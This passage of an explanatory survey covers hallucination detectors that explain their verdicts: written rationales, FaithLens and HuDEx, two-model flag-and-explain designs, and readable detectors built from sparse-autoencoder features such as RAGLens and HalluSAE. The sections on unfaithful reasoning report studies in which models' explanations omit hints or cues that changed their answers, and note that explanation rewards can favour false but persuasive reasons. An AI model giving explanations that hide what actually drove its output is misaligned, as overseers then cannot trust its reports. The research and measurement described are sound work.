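I think the reply succeeds for visible mistakes, but it doesn't help much with missing claims or missing evidence.

The patient can easily compare a one-sentence answer with its two claims, but few people would notice one missing claim in a list of fifty. To confirm that a source doesn't support a claim, they would have to search the source themselves. The reply also works only if people open the evidence, and only experiments with users can show whether they do.

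Even correct and complete evidence shows only that the verdict is right, not why the network reached it. That may be enough for the patient, but the clinic's developers would need to know whether the entailment model was reacting to any two-digit number, because it might then reject "34" even when the passage gives it as Dr Lee's age.

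## Can a detector explain its verdict in its own words?

A detector built on a language model can write reasons as well as a label. For the answer about Dr Lee, it might return "hallucinated" along with the sentence "The passage says when Dr Lee joined but gives no age". Researchers call this kind of written explanation a rationale. A rationale can also contain hallucinations, because a language model generates it.

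### Reasons before the verdict or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the order of the rationale and the label matters. Let x be the passage and the answer, e the rationale and y the label. A detector that reasons first and then decides works in this order:

P(e, y | x) = P(e | x) × P(y | x, e).

A detector that decides first and then justifies the decision works the other way round:

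P(e, y | x) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y).

A detector's written reasons can influence its label only if they come before it. Reasons written afterwards may still draw on the same hidden states as the label. Developers can also pass the label to a separate model that writes the rationale, in which case the label and the rationale share no hidden states.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, trained a detector for answers about aerial and satellite images to output a label and a type of error first, then the cause, the visual evidence and a justification. Three larger models voted on the labels of the training examples, but one of them wrote most of the explanations. The last stage of training rewarded correct labels and types, a valid format and brevity, but not the content of the explanation. Nothing in that stage therefore connected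 the justification to whatever produced the label.

### Explanations from a larger model

Most hallucination datasets contain labels but no explanations, so developers must get them elsewhere. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated them with Llama 3 70B. They gave it examples from FaithDial and two parts of HaluEval, and it wrote an explanation and its own label for each. They kept an explanation only if that label matched the dataset's, which happened in 93.7 per cent of cases, and people checked a random sample. A fourth dataset, FactCHD, already had explanations. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, also called HuDEx, to detect hallucinations and explain them, using a separate prompt for each task.

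The filter removes explanations that argue for the wrong label, but those that pass may still be wrong. Llama 3 70B was right only 48 to 83 per cent of the time when used as an ordinary detector on test examples from the same three collections. It may have done better while writing explanations because the prompt revealed the label. If so, a match shows only that Llama repeated the label.

HuDEx was more accurate than both larger models on all four datasets that it had trained on. The last two rows show parts of HaluEval that were not in its training data:

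| Test set | HuDEx (8B) | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval dialogue | 80.6% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval questions | 89.6% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| FactCHD | 70.3% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| FaithDial | 58.8% | 47.9% | 50.6% |
| HaluEval summaries | 77.9% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| HaluEval general queries | 72.6% | 76.2% | 78.0% |

Some of the lead on HaluEval could come from style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that wording alone nearly always separates the benchmark's correct answers from its hallucinated ones. A detector could learn to flag answers by their wording and still write rationales about facts, because the explanations it trained on are about facts.

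Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that when HuDEx doesn't have enough source text, it relies on the model's stored knowledge, which can introduce hallucinations into its explanations. For example, it might justify flagging Dr Lee's age by inventing a different one.

### Rewarding explanations that help another model

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called FaithLens using a reward for its explanations. It reads a document and a claim, then writes its reasoning, a shorter explanation for the user and a label, in that order.

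The training data started as document-claim pairs from public datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large open reasoning model, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a label for each pair, and the team discarded every example with a wrong label. They then tested whether the explanation helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. An example stayed only if

PPL(correct label | document, claim, reasoning, explanation) < PPL(correct label | document, claim, reasoning).

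If the label is a single token, its perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. An explanation that raised the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.85 would lower the perplexity from 1.43 to 1.18, so the example would stay.

Discarding wrong labels tends to leave the easy cases, so the team used another filter to keep the data varied. They sorted the pairs into groups of similar material and took the most central pair from each. They kept a candidate only if showing it to the model as a worked example lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least half of these central pairs. With filtering, FaithLens needed 28,000 training examples instead of 52,000. In the supervised stage, the Llama model learned to imitate the remaining reasoning, explanations and labels.

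Reinforcement learning followed, on a separate set of documents. The model wrote several outputs for each pair, and training made the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the sum of three terms, each either 0 or 1:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format.

R_pred is 1 if FaithLens's label is correct, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout. To calculate R_exp, the program gives the document, the claim and the explanation to an untuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Si and colleagues call a novice-level model. The novice model doesn't receive FaithLens's reasoning or label. R_exp is 1 if the novice model predicts the correct label and 0 otherwise.

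Three invented outputs for Dr Lee's age show what this rewards:

| Explanation | FaithLens's label | Novice's label | R_pred | R_exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The passage gives no age for Dr Lee." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 1 | 1 |
| "The claim has some weaknesses." | Hallucinated | Grounded | 1 | 0 |
| "The passage gives Dr Lee's age as 41." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 1 | 1 |

The reward rightly penalizes the vague explanation. But the false explanation gets the same reward as the true one if it leads the novice model to the correct label. The novice also has the document, so it might not be misled, but a model that weak is an unreliable check. The reward also doesn't test whether the explanation describes how FaithLens reached its label. Suppose FaithLens had learned to flag any claim with a number in it. An explanation that stated this rule might not lead the novice to the correct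 label, while one that cited the missing age probably would, so training would favour the second.

The verdicts are good for a model of this size. Si and colleagues measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound claims, on 12 datasets:

| Detector | Average of 12 datasets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | 85.9 |
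| o3 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untuned | 56.3 | 52.0 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 perform about equally well. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets, but FaithLens won by wide margins on two of the others. They differ mainly in price, with FaithLens costing about 10 cents for 1,200 claims and GPT-5.2 costing $15.30. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) also built a small detector that reasons. It slightly outperformed GPT-4o, with a balanced accuracy of 77.1 per cent against 75.9.

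The explanation reward did little to improve FaithLens's verdicts. Without it, the average fell only to 85.7, whereas without the filters it fell to 81.2. A version trained on all 52,000 examples with labels alone scored 79.1. The reward had more effect on how a judge model rated the explanations, but those ratings don't measure whether the explanations are true to the detector.

### What reasoning does to the score

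Reasoning before the verdict makes a detector more accurate overall, but it can make its confidence less useful. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran Lynx with and without its reasoning on six RAG datasets. They measured accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5. They also measured recall at a much stricter threshold that flags at most 1 per cent of sound answers:

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms |
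|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, with reasoning | 83.0% | 35.4% |
| Lynx-8B, without | 71.9% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, with reasoning | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Lynx-70B, without | 76.4% | 55.9% |

At the usual threshold, Lynx-8B with reasoning wrongly flagged 17.3 per cent of sound answers. A clinic that could not tolerate so many false alarms would need the strict threshold. If 50 of the clinic's 1,000 answers were ungrounded, Lynx-8B at the strict threshold would catch about 18 of them with reasoning and 23 without.

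To find out why, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each label. In false alarms, the probability of the wrong label climbed as the reasoning went on, often to near certainty. In a related test of content safety, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 to 99 per cent for a harmless request for a video script. Wrong verdicts then score as high as right ones, and no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the strengths of each.

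Some of the rise in probability was inevitable, because the team averaged only cases that ended in a false alarm. Even so, the example shows a verdict changing while the model writes. If the label had already been settled and the reasoning had no effect on it, the probability would have been high from the start.

### A small classifier that flags and a large model that explains

Generating an explanation of the verdict on every answer is slow. In *SLM Meets LLM*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster design in which a small classifier checks every sentence and a large model explains only the flagged ones. Hallucinations are fairly rare in ordinary use, so most answers never reach the large model.

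The explainer may find no error in a flagged sentence. If it is told only to explain the error, it might write that the passage supports the sentence, and the user would see a warning next to a reason to ignore it. It might also invent an error to justify the flag.

The team tested this with GPT-4-turbo as the explainer. Instead of using a real classifier, they flagged every sentence in samples from four datasets, whether or not it was hallucinated. Human annotators then checked whether each explanation argued that the sentence was a hallucination.

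One prompt let GPT-4-turbo answer "UNKNOWN" if it could find no error. It rarely did so, and gave that answer in only 8 to 42 per cent of the cases where its explanation contradicted the flag. After the team removed the "UNKNOWN" answers, roughly 10 to 47 per cent of the remaining explanations still contradicted the flag. This last range is calculated from the published precision and recall.

Another prompt, which worked far better, listed 11 kinds of error, such as a wrong number or a claim missing from the source, and a twelfth category for anything else, including sentences with no error. The twelfth category caught at least 99.7 per cent of the contradictory explanations, and only about 0.1 to 1 per cent of the explanations left after filtering contradicted the flag.

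When the explainer rejects a flag, the system can withhold the sentence or send the case back to improve the classifier. A developer might be tempted to drop the flag instead. How safe that is depends on how often the explainer is right:

| Dataset | Flags rejected | Sound sentences cleared | Real hallucinations cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (factual claims) | 57% | 78% | 2% |
| NHNET (news headlines) | 68% | 82% | 40% |
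| HaluEval questions | 34% | 61% | 7% |
| HaluEval summaries | 44% | 67% | 21% |

Hu and colleagues report the share of sound sentences cleared, and the other two columns can be calculated from their precision figures and the size of each dataset. The share of flags rejected is high because at least half the flagged sentences in every dataset were sound. A better classifier would flag fewer sound sentences, so the explainer would have fewer flags to reject.

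In the earlier clinic example, a detector raised 135 flags, of which 40 were right. If an explainer performed as GPT-4-turbo did on HaluEval questions, dropping the flags it rejected would remove about 58 of the 95 false alarms and three of the correct flags. Half of the remaining 74 flags would be right, up from 30 per cent. On headlines, dropping the rejected flags would have discarded two-fifths of the real hallucinations.

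Developers still use this two-model design with newer models. In HaluGate, part of the *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a system that directs requests to different models, a token classifier marks doubtful phrases. An entailment model then classifies how each phrase relates to the source. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses a similar pair to evaluate the assistant's answers. Lynx-70B checks each answer and gives its reasoning. GPT-5 then sorts every flag into one of five categories, and only contradictions and unsupported additions count as hallucinations. By that standard, 36 to 57 per cent of Lynx's flags were right. Lynx had also given written reasoning for the rest, which were mostly omissions and refusals to answer.

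A low rate of inconsistency shows only that the explanation agrees with the flag. GPT-4-turbo received the small classifier's verdict but no information about how the classifier had reached it. Its explanation is therefore its own assessment of the text and may not match the classifier's reason for flagging the sentence, which could have been the sentence's length.

### True reasons that are not the detector's reasons

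The main objection to rationales, that they may not give the real reason for a verdict, applies to all of these designs. A detector that flags any two-digit number could still write "The passage gives no age for Dr Lee", which is true and relevant but isn't why it flagged the sentence.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them.

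Models that judge answers can also leave out of their explanations something that influenced their choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and then briefly explain why. Each answer carried an invented date, either 1950 or 2025, and the team then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet none of its reasons mentioned a date. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned the date in about half of their reasons for factual questions, but almost never when judging creative writing. The study used older models, and they were comparing answers rather than detecting hallucinations. They also gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons could not have influenced the choice.

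Models that reason before answering mention such influences more often, but not reliably. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests with the same kinds of hint found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

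The user may also see less than the model wrote. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. FaithLens also separates its reasoning from the short explanation meant for the user, so a cause that appears in the reasoning could be missing from the explanation.

Even reasoning that omits nothing may have little effect on the verdict. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on sentiment and mathematics by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18 per cent of the removals changed the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. The test has the same weakness as deleting single words, since removing a sentence changes nothing if another sentence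 repeats its content.

Developers can limit the problem by making the verdict depend on written evidence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that when judges compared summaries, their explanations shifted to fit irrelevant or false labels attached to the texts. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes that quote the source. The program then locks the notes, and the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone. This made both rankings and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. A clinic's detector could likewise note "joined in 2015; no age given" and decide from that. An irrelevant cue could still affect which quotations the judge selects, so the notes may not be the whole cause of the verdict.

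Another option is to train models to reason more faithfully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains from such training on particular measures of faithfulness may not carry over to others. Buyers also can't easily compare how faithfully models reason. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests, but no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

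### Does the user need to know the mechanism?

One reply from defenders of rationales is that leaving out an influence doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a detector responded to both the missing age and the presence of a number, a rationale that mentioned only the age would be incomplete but partly accurate.

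The other reply, which also applies to lists of evidence, is that a user who can check the stated reason may not need to know how the detector reached its verdict. Checking the reason also exposes some bad detectors. If the passage did give Dr Lee's age as 34, a detector that flagged every number would have to give a false reason for flagging this one, and the patient could notice that.

This reply is convincing when a flag can be checked against a short source, especially if the rationale quotes the conflicting words. It is weaker when there is no source and the rationale relies on the model's memory. It also depends on people checking the rationale, and experiments on persuasion suggest that they often don't.

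The reply hardly works for answers that the detector passes. Users can check a rationale such as "The passage supports every claim" as easily as a warning, but a user who did so for every answer would no longer need the detector. The user therefore has to trust the process that produced the verdict, and a rationale may not describe that process.

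## Can a detector be built from parts that people can read?

A written rationale may not describe the calculation behind a verdict, so some researchers try to make the calculation readable. A linear probe comes close because its score is a sum, but it adds up thousands of unnamed values from a hidden state. A readable detector would keep the sum but use named inputs, such as "unsupported number".

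### Turning hidden states into named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe theirs with two equations. An encoder calculates the features z from the hidden state h:

z = JumpReLU(W h + b).

W and b are learned numbers, and JumpReLU sets any result below a threshold to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the active features:

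h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where dₖ is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to feature k. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild h accurately while using few features at a time. The public SAEs for the model Gemma-2-9B turn the 3,584 numbers of a hidden state into 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a typical token. With so many available, each feature can stand for something narrow.

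After a feature has been learned, researchers work out what it means by collecting the passages in which it is most active. A person or a language model then looks for what those passages have in common and names the feature.

### One curve per feature

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₙ(zₙ).

Here p is the probability that the answer is hallucinated, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. β₀ is a fixed starting value. Each f is a curve that the program learns from labelled examples and that anyone can plot. In a linear probe every curve is a straight line, whereas a GAM's curve might stay flat until the feature reaches a value of 2, rise steeply and then level off.

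In a GAM of this kind, the effect of one feature cannot depend on another. The model could not learn, for instance, that an unsupported number matters only in answers about people. This restriction also makes the model readable, because each curve means the same thing for every answer.

### How RAGLens works

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) combines the two techniques in a detector called RAGLens. A language model reads the source, the question and the finished answer. At each token of the answer, an SAE converts the hidden state from one layer into features. Because the model has read the source before the answer, RAGLens relies on these hidden states to reflect the source and never compares the two texts directly.

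The training labels apply to whole answers, so RAGLens needs one value per feature for the whole answer. It takes the highest value that the feature reaches at any token:

z̄ₖ = max over t of zₖ(t).

A long answer can be sound except for one invented number, and averaging a feature over every token can hide that error. If a feature has a value of 6 at one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 6 but its average is 0.06. On summaries from RAGTruth, a detector that used the maximum had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for a version that used only the last token.

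Taking the maximum could also bring back the length shortcut. If a feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active at any given token, it will be active somewhere in about 1 per cent of ten-token answers and 18 per cent of 200-token answers. The maximum therefore depends partly on answer length. Xiong and colleagues' mathematical argument for using the maximum assumes that hallucinated and sound answers are equally long.

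The next step discards most of the features. RAGLens ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about the label y:

I(z̄; y) = Σ p(z̄, y) log₂ [ p(z̄, y) / (p(z̄) p(y)) ].

Mutual information is summed over both labels and 50 ranges of feature values. Suppose half the answers are hallucinated, and a feature is active in 40 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Its mutual information is about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1. A feature that is equally common in both groups scores 0. RAGLens keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring features and fits a generalized additive model (GAM) to them, with at most 32 steps in each curve.

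### The sum for Dr Lee

Feature 22790 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of those that Xiong and colleagues examined, fits Dr Lee's case very well. It is named "unsupported numeric/time specifics", and in one published example it is active on the words "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source mentions no age. Its curve rises steadily, so a higher value always makes a hallucination verdict more likely. Feature 17721 has the opposite effect. It tends to be active on prominent words that the source supports, such as "arrested" in a sentence that repeats the source's wording.

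Suppose that RAGLens produced the clinic's score of 0.87, with these invented contributions in log-odds:

| Part of the sum | Contribution | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Unsupported number | +3.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Grounded words | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| All other features | +1.1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The clinic could tell the patient that the score is high mainly because of a number that the source doesn't seem to support. Without that contribution, the total would be −1.5 and the probability 0.18. These contributions are the terms that the GAM adds, whereas LIME and similar methods have to approximate a detector.

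The last row combines 998 curves, which together add 1.1. Without them, the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.8, so the patient would see a decisive part of the explanation only as "other". Some of the features behind these curves may also overlap with the named ones. Llama-3.1-8B has another feature, 37877, for "precise numeric spans" that the retrieved passages don't support. If the two features are usually active together, two versions of RAGLens could split the 3.4 differently while giving nearly the same scores, as can happen with overlapping inputs to a linear probe.

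A bigger problem is that RAGLens makes only the last step of the calculation, the sum, readable. The table shows that feature 22790 was active, but not how an 8-billion-parameter network came to treat "34" differently from "2015".

Where a feature activates can also confuse a reader. Feature 22790 activates before the invented number, on "of" in "at the age of". Other features activate on the error or after it, and the distance varies. A page that highlighted the token where the feature is most active might therefore mark "of" and leave "34" unmarked.

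### Does readability cost accuracy?

RAGLens did better than the other detectors that Xiong and colleagues tested on answers from two Llama-2 models. These are some of the AUROC figures on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a set of questions that each come with a relevant document:

| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
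| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SAPLMA | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

ReDeEP is also partly readable. It compares how much the generator draws on the supplied text with how much it adds from stored knowledge, so a high score roughly means that the generator relied too little on the text and too much on stored knowledge. But these two measurements can't distinguish an invented age from an invented opening time.

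RAGTruth's mix of tasks can't explain RAGLens's lead. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer. It performs almost as well as ReDeEP and SAPLMA but is useless within a single task. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested versions of RAGLens on one task each, and these still scored 0.82 on summaries, 0.88 on question answering and 0.85 on data-to-text. These versions could still have learned narrower shortcuts, such as length.

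The GAM also beat two less readable models that Xiong and colleagues trained on the same features, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It beat logistic regression, which can fit only straight-line effects, by 0.04 to 0.05 on each RAGTruth task. This suggests that the features have curved individual effects that combine mostly by addition. The more complex models may have overfitted to a limited number of labelled answers, so they might overtake the GAM with more data.

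The SAE's contribution to accuracy is less clear. When Xiong and colleagues replaced its features with raw positions in the hidden state and changed nothing else, the results were about the same as long as the detector could use many inputs. The SAE features were better only when the detector was limited to a few inputs, particularly on single-task datasets. So an SAE mostly makes explanations shorter and more readable, with little loss in accuracy.

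One result suggests that some accuracy depends on less readable information. On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, features worked better when the program used their values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on RAGTruth and from 0.56 to 0.69 on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries. Before that step, nearly every feature has some value at every token. Researchers name features after the passages in which they are most active, so the name may poorly describe what a low value means.

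Detectors that read only text may still be more accurate. RAGLens had a macro-F1 of 0.76 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, whereas FaithLens reached 0.87 on RAGTruth. The two tests used different selections of texts.

### Curves that fit one dataset

RAGLens loses accuracy when the texts change. Xiong and colleagues trained versions on three datasets and tested each on all three. AggreFact, like TofuEval, contains only summaries. The AUROC figures are for Llama-2-7B:

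| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The version trained on RAGTruth, which has the most varied tasks, generalized best. The one trained on AggreFact did barely better than chance on RAGTruth, yet its table for each verdict would have looked just as precise. Versions trained on one RAGTruth task could do as badly on another; one trained on data-to-text scored 0.54 on summaries.

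One reason may be that some of the features, judging by their names, are specific to local businesses, which RAGTruth's data-to-text answers describe. In Llama-2-13B, the features linked to hallucination include one for claims about outdoor seating and another for opening hours and ratings. Neither would help much with a question about Dr Lee. A clinic would need to label some of its own answers and fit new curves.

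Readable parts give the clinic an advantage because a developer who looked through the list could find the outdoor-seating feature and remove its curve before the detector went into use. The corresponding weakness in an ordinary probe would show up only as a lower score on new data.

### Helping a model revise its answer

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the explanations are useful to a language model. They took 450 RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B and asked the same model to revise them. One prompt said only that the answer contained hallucinations. The other also listed the words that RAGLens had picked out. Human annotators checked 45 of the answers, and three language models judged whether the answers agreed with their sources. The figures are the percentages that still contained hallucinations:

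| Judge | Original answer | After a bare warning | After a warning with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (45 answers) | 71% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| o3 | 64% | 60% | 59% |

Marking the words helped according to every judge, but the human result is based on very few answers. The percentages correspond to 32, 28 and 25 of the 45, so the marked words made a difference of three answers. The annotators also agreed with each other only 78 per cent of the time. With language models as judges, the benefit was smaller, between about 1.5 and 3 percentage points.

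The experiment had no version with randomly marked words, so some of the improvement might come from a more specific request rather than from accurate marks. Deleting a marked phrase would also count as a success. For example, the revised answer "Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015" would contain no hallucination, but it would not give the patient an age.

The prompt also left out the names of the features. The test therefore supports telling a model where its error is, which a span-level detector could also do. It doesn't show whether giving the model a feature's name, such as "unsupported number", would help.

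### What causes the error?

Xiong and colleagues found evidence that feature 22790 makes Llama-3.1-8B less likely to invent a number, although a patient who read "unsupported number: +3.4" might conclude that this feature made the chatbot invent the age. They stopped the model after "at the age", changed the feature's value by hand and let the model continue. With the feature at 0 the model wrote "of 25", at −20 it wrote "of 30", and at 20 it wrote "of an unspecified age". In a similar test on a release date, it wrote "in 2016" at −20 and "in an unspecified time frame" at 20.

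Raising the feature made the model more careful, so the feature looks like a warning sign that was too weak to stop the error. Mutual information doesn't show whether a feature is a warning sign or a cause, because both are more common in hallucinated answers. Two published examples are too few to show how reliably the feature makes the model more careful. The detector can use the feature in either case, but switching it off to prevent invented ages might make the model invent more of them.

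HalluSAE chooses its features by their likely effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers of Gemma-2-9B where the features of wrong answers moved furthest from the average for factual answers, and settled on layers 23 to 35 of 42. Within those layers they calculated how strongly each feature favours the wrong word over the right one:

Cᵢ = zᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_right).

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a list of numbers for that token. If a feature has a value of 8 and each unit adds 0.3 to the wrong token's lead over the right one, the feature adds 2.4 in total, which multiplies the odds of the wrong token against the right one by about 11. HalluSAE keeps the 100 features with the largest average effect and feeds them to a logistic regression.

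Some of these features correspond to specific mistakes. One was highly active when the model gave 1993 in place of another year, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. A label naming the mistake would tell a user much more than a score. But Chen and colleagues selected their four published features partly because high values occurred only in wrong answers. A feature that simply promotes "1993" would also help the model when 1993 is the right answer, but if the test set had few such questions, the feature would appear to be active only in errors.

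HalluSAE's AUROC was 0.93 on HaluEval, against 0.84 for HaloScope, the best of the other methods. On trivia questions from a different dataset, the two were almost level, at 0.80 and 0.79. Random features from the same layers scored only 0.71 to 0.76 on HaluEval, so the choice of features matters. The benefit of choosing particular layers is less clear, because using all 42 scored 0.91 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.85 in another that appears to have the same set-up.

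The formula for C also only estimates a feature's causal effect. It assumes that the feature's contribution reaches the output unchanged, although a feature in layer 23 still has 18 layers of processing ahead of it. Changing the features and observing the answer would test this effect directly, but Chen and colleagues describe that as a promising direction for future work. Their method also requires a correct word to compare with the wrong one during training, so it suits factual questions better than cases like Dr Lee's age, for which the passage contains no correct alternative.

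Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, look for causes in the connections between words. Their detector treats the generator's hidden states as points in a graph and its attention weights as links between them. Many of the links are noise, such as strong attention to a formatting symbol. CausalGaze therefore multiplies each attention weight A by the gradient of the detector's loss L, which measures how wrong its verdict is:

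S = | A × ∂L/∂A |.

A link gets a high value only if it is strong and a small change in it would affect the loss. A learned filter uses these values to weaken some links and strengthen others, and a graph neural network then classifies the filtered graph. CausalGaze scored higher than HaluGNN, an earlier detector that used the unfiltered graph, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gains in AUROC ranged from almost zero to 0.05.

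In the team's published example, the filter cut the link from "ideas" to "drugs" in a false answer and kept the one from "ideas" to "sources" in a true answer to the same question. Kong and colleagues suggest that the words in the false answer often appear together in training text without any real dependence between them. The calculation doesn't establish this, because it uses the detector's loss, and the filter changes the graph that the detector receives while the generator's answer stays the same. CausalGaze therefore identifies influences on the verdict, which can help explain the detector but not why the generator went wrong. The final classifier is also a neural network, so readers can't add up its parts as they can in RAGLens.

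A graph can be easier to read if its points are phrases. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace how much each part of an answer drew on the source and how much on the words already written. They observed that hallucinated parts depend more on the earlier words. For Dr Lee, the graph might show that "at the age of 34" drew little on the clinic's passage. A small language model then uses each phrase and its strongest connections to decide whether the phrase is hallucinated, but people can't read how it reaches that decision.

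### Can people rely on the names?

The explanation given to Dr Lee is accurate only if the name "unsupported number" is. GPT-5 chose that name after reading 24 examples, half of which activated the feature most strongly and half of which were spread over its activation range. The prompt called the feature "hallucination-related" and asked what kind of hallucination it detected, if any. That wording may have encouraged GPT-5 to describe a feature that responds to precise numbers in general as one that responds to unsupported numbers.

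Some evidence supports the name. Xiong and colleagues searched 10,000 ordinary chat conversations and found the feature highly active where a summary of a doctor's appointment mentioned symptoms "for the past two days". They also edited source texts to check that the similar feature 37877 depended on what the source contained. They then gave GPT-5 only the name of feature 22790 and asked it to predict the feature's strength in 24 new examples. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation.

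A feature's name can also correctly describe the texts that activate it even though the feature stays inactive on many other texts that fit the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature. Of the 1,347 features they examined, all with high interpretability scores, most responded reliably, but 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. People compared a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with the originals and judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, close to the 83 per cent for genuine examples. The failures were therefore probably not due to flaws in the new texts.

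The 6 per cent failure rate is hard to apply to a hallucination detector because Tian and colleagues tested general features and had already excluded many that were rare or depended on a longer context. But if feature 22790 misses some unsupported numbers, a patient can't take its absence from an explanation to mean that the numbers in the answer are supported. SAEs with more features also had lower average sensitivity, so developers can't count on a larger SAE to solve the problem.

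### Are sparse autoencoders needed?

A language model already contains units that resemble SAE features. Each of its neurons calculates one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are readable after all, a detector could use them directly, and its developers would not have to train a second network that only approximates the first.

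In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

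Other studies support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

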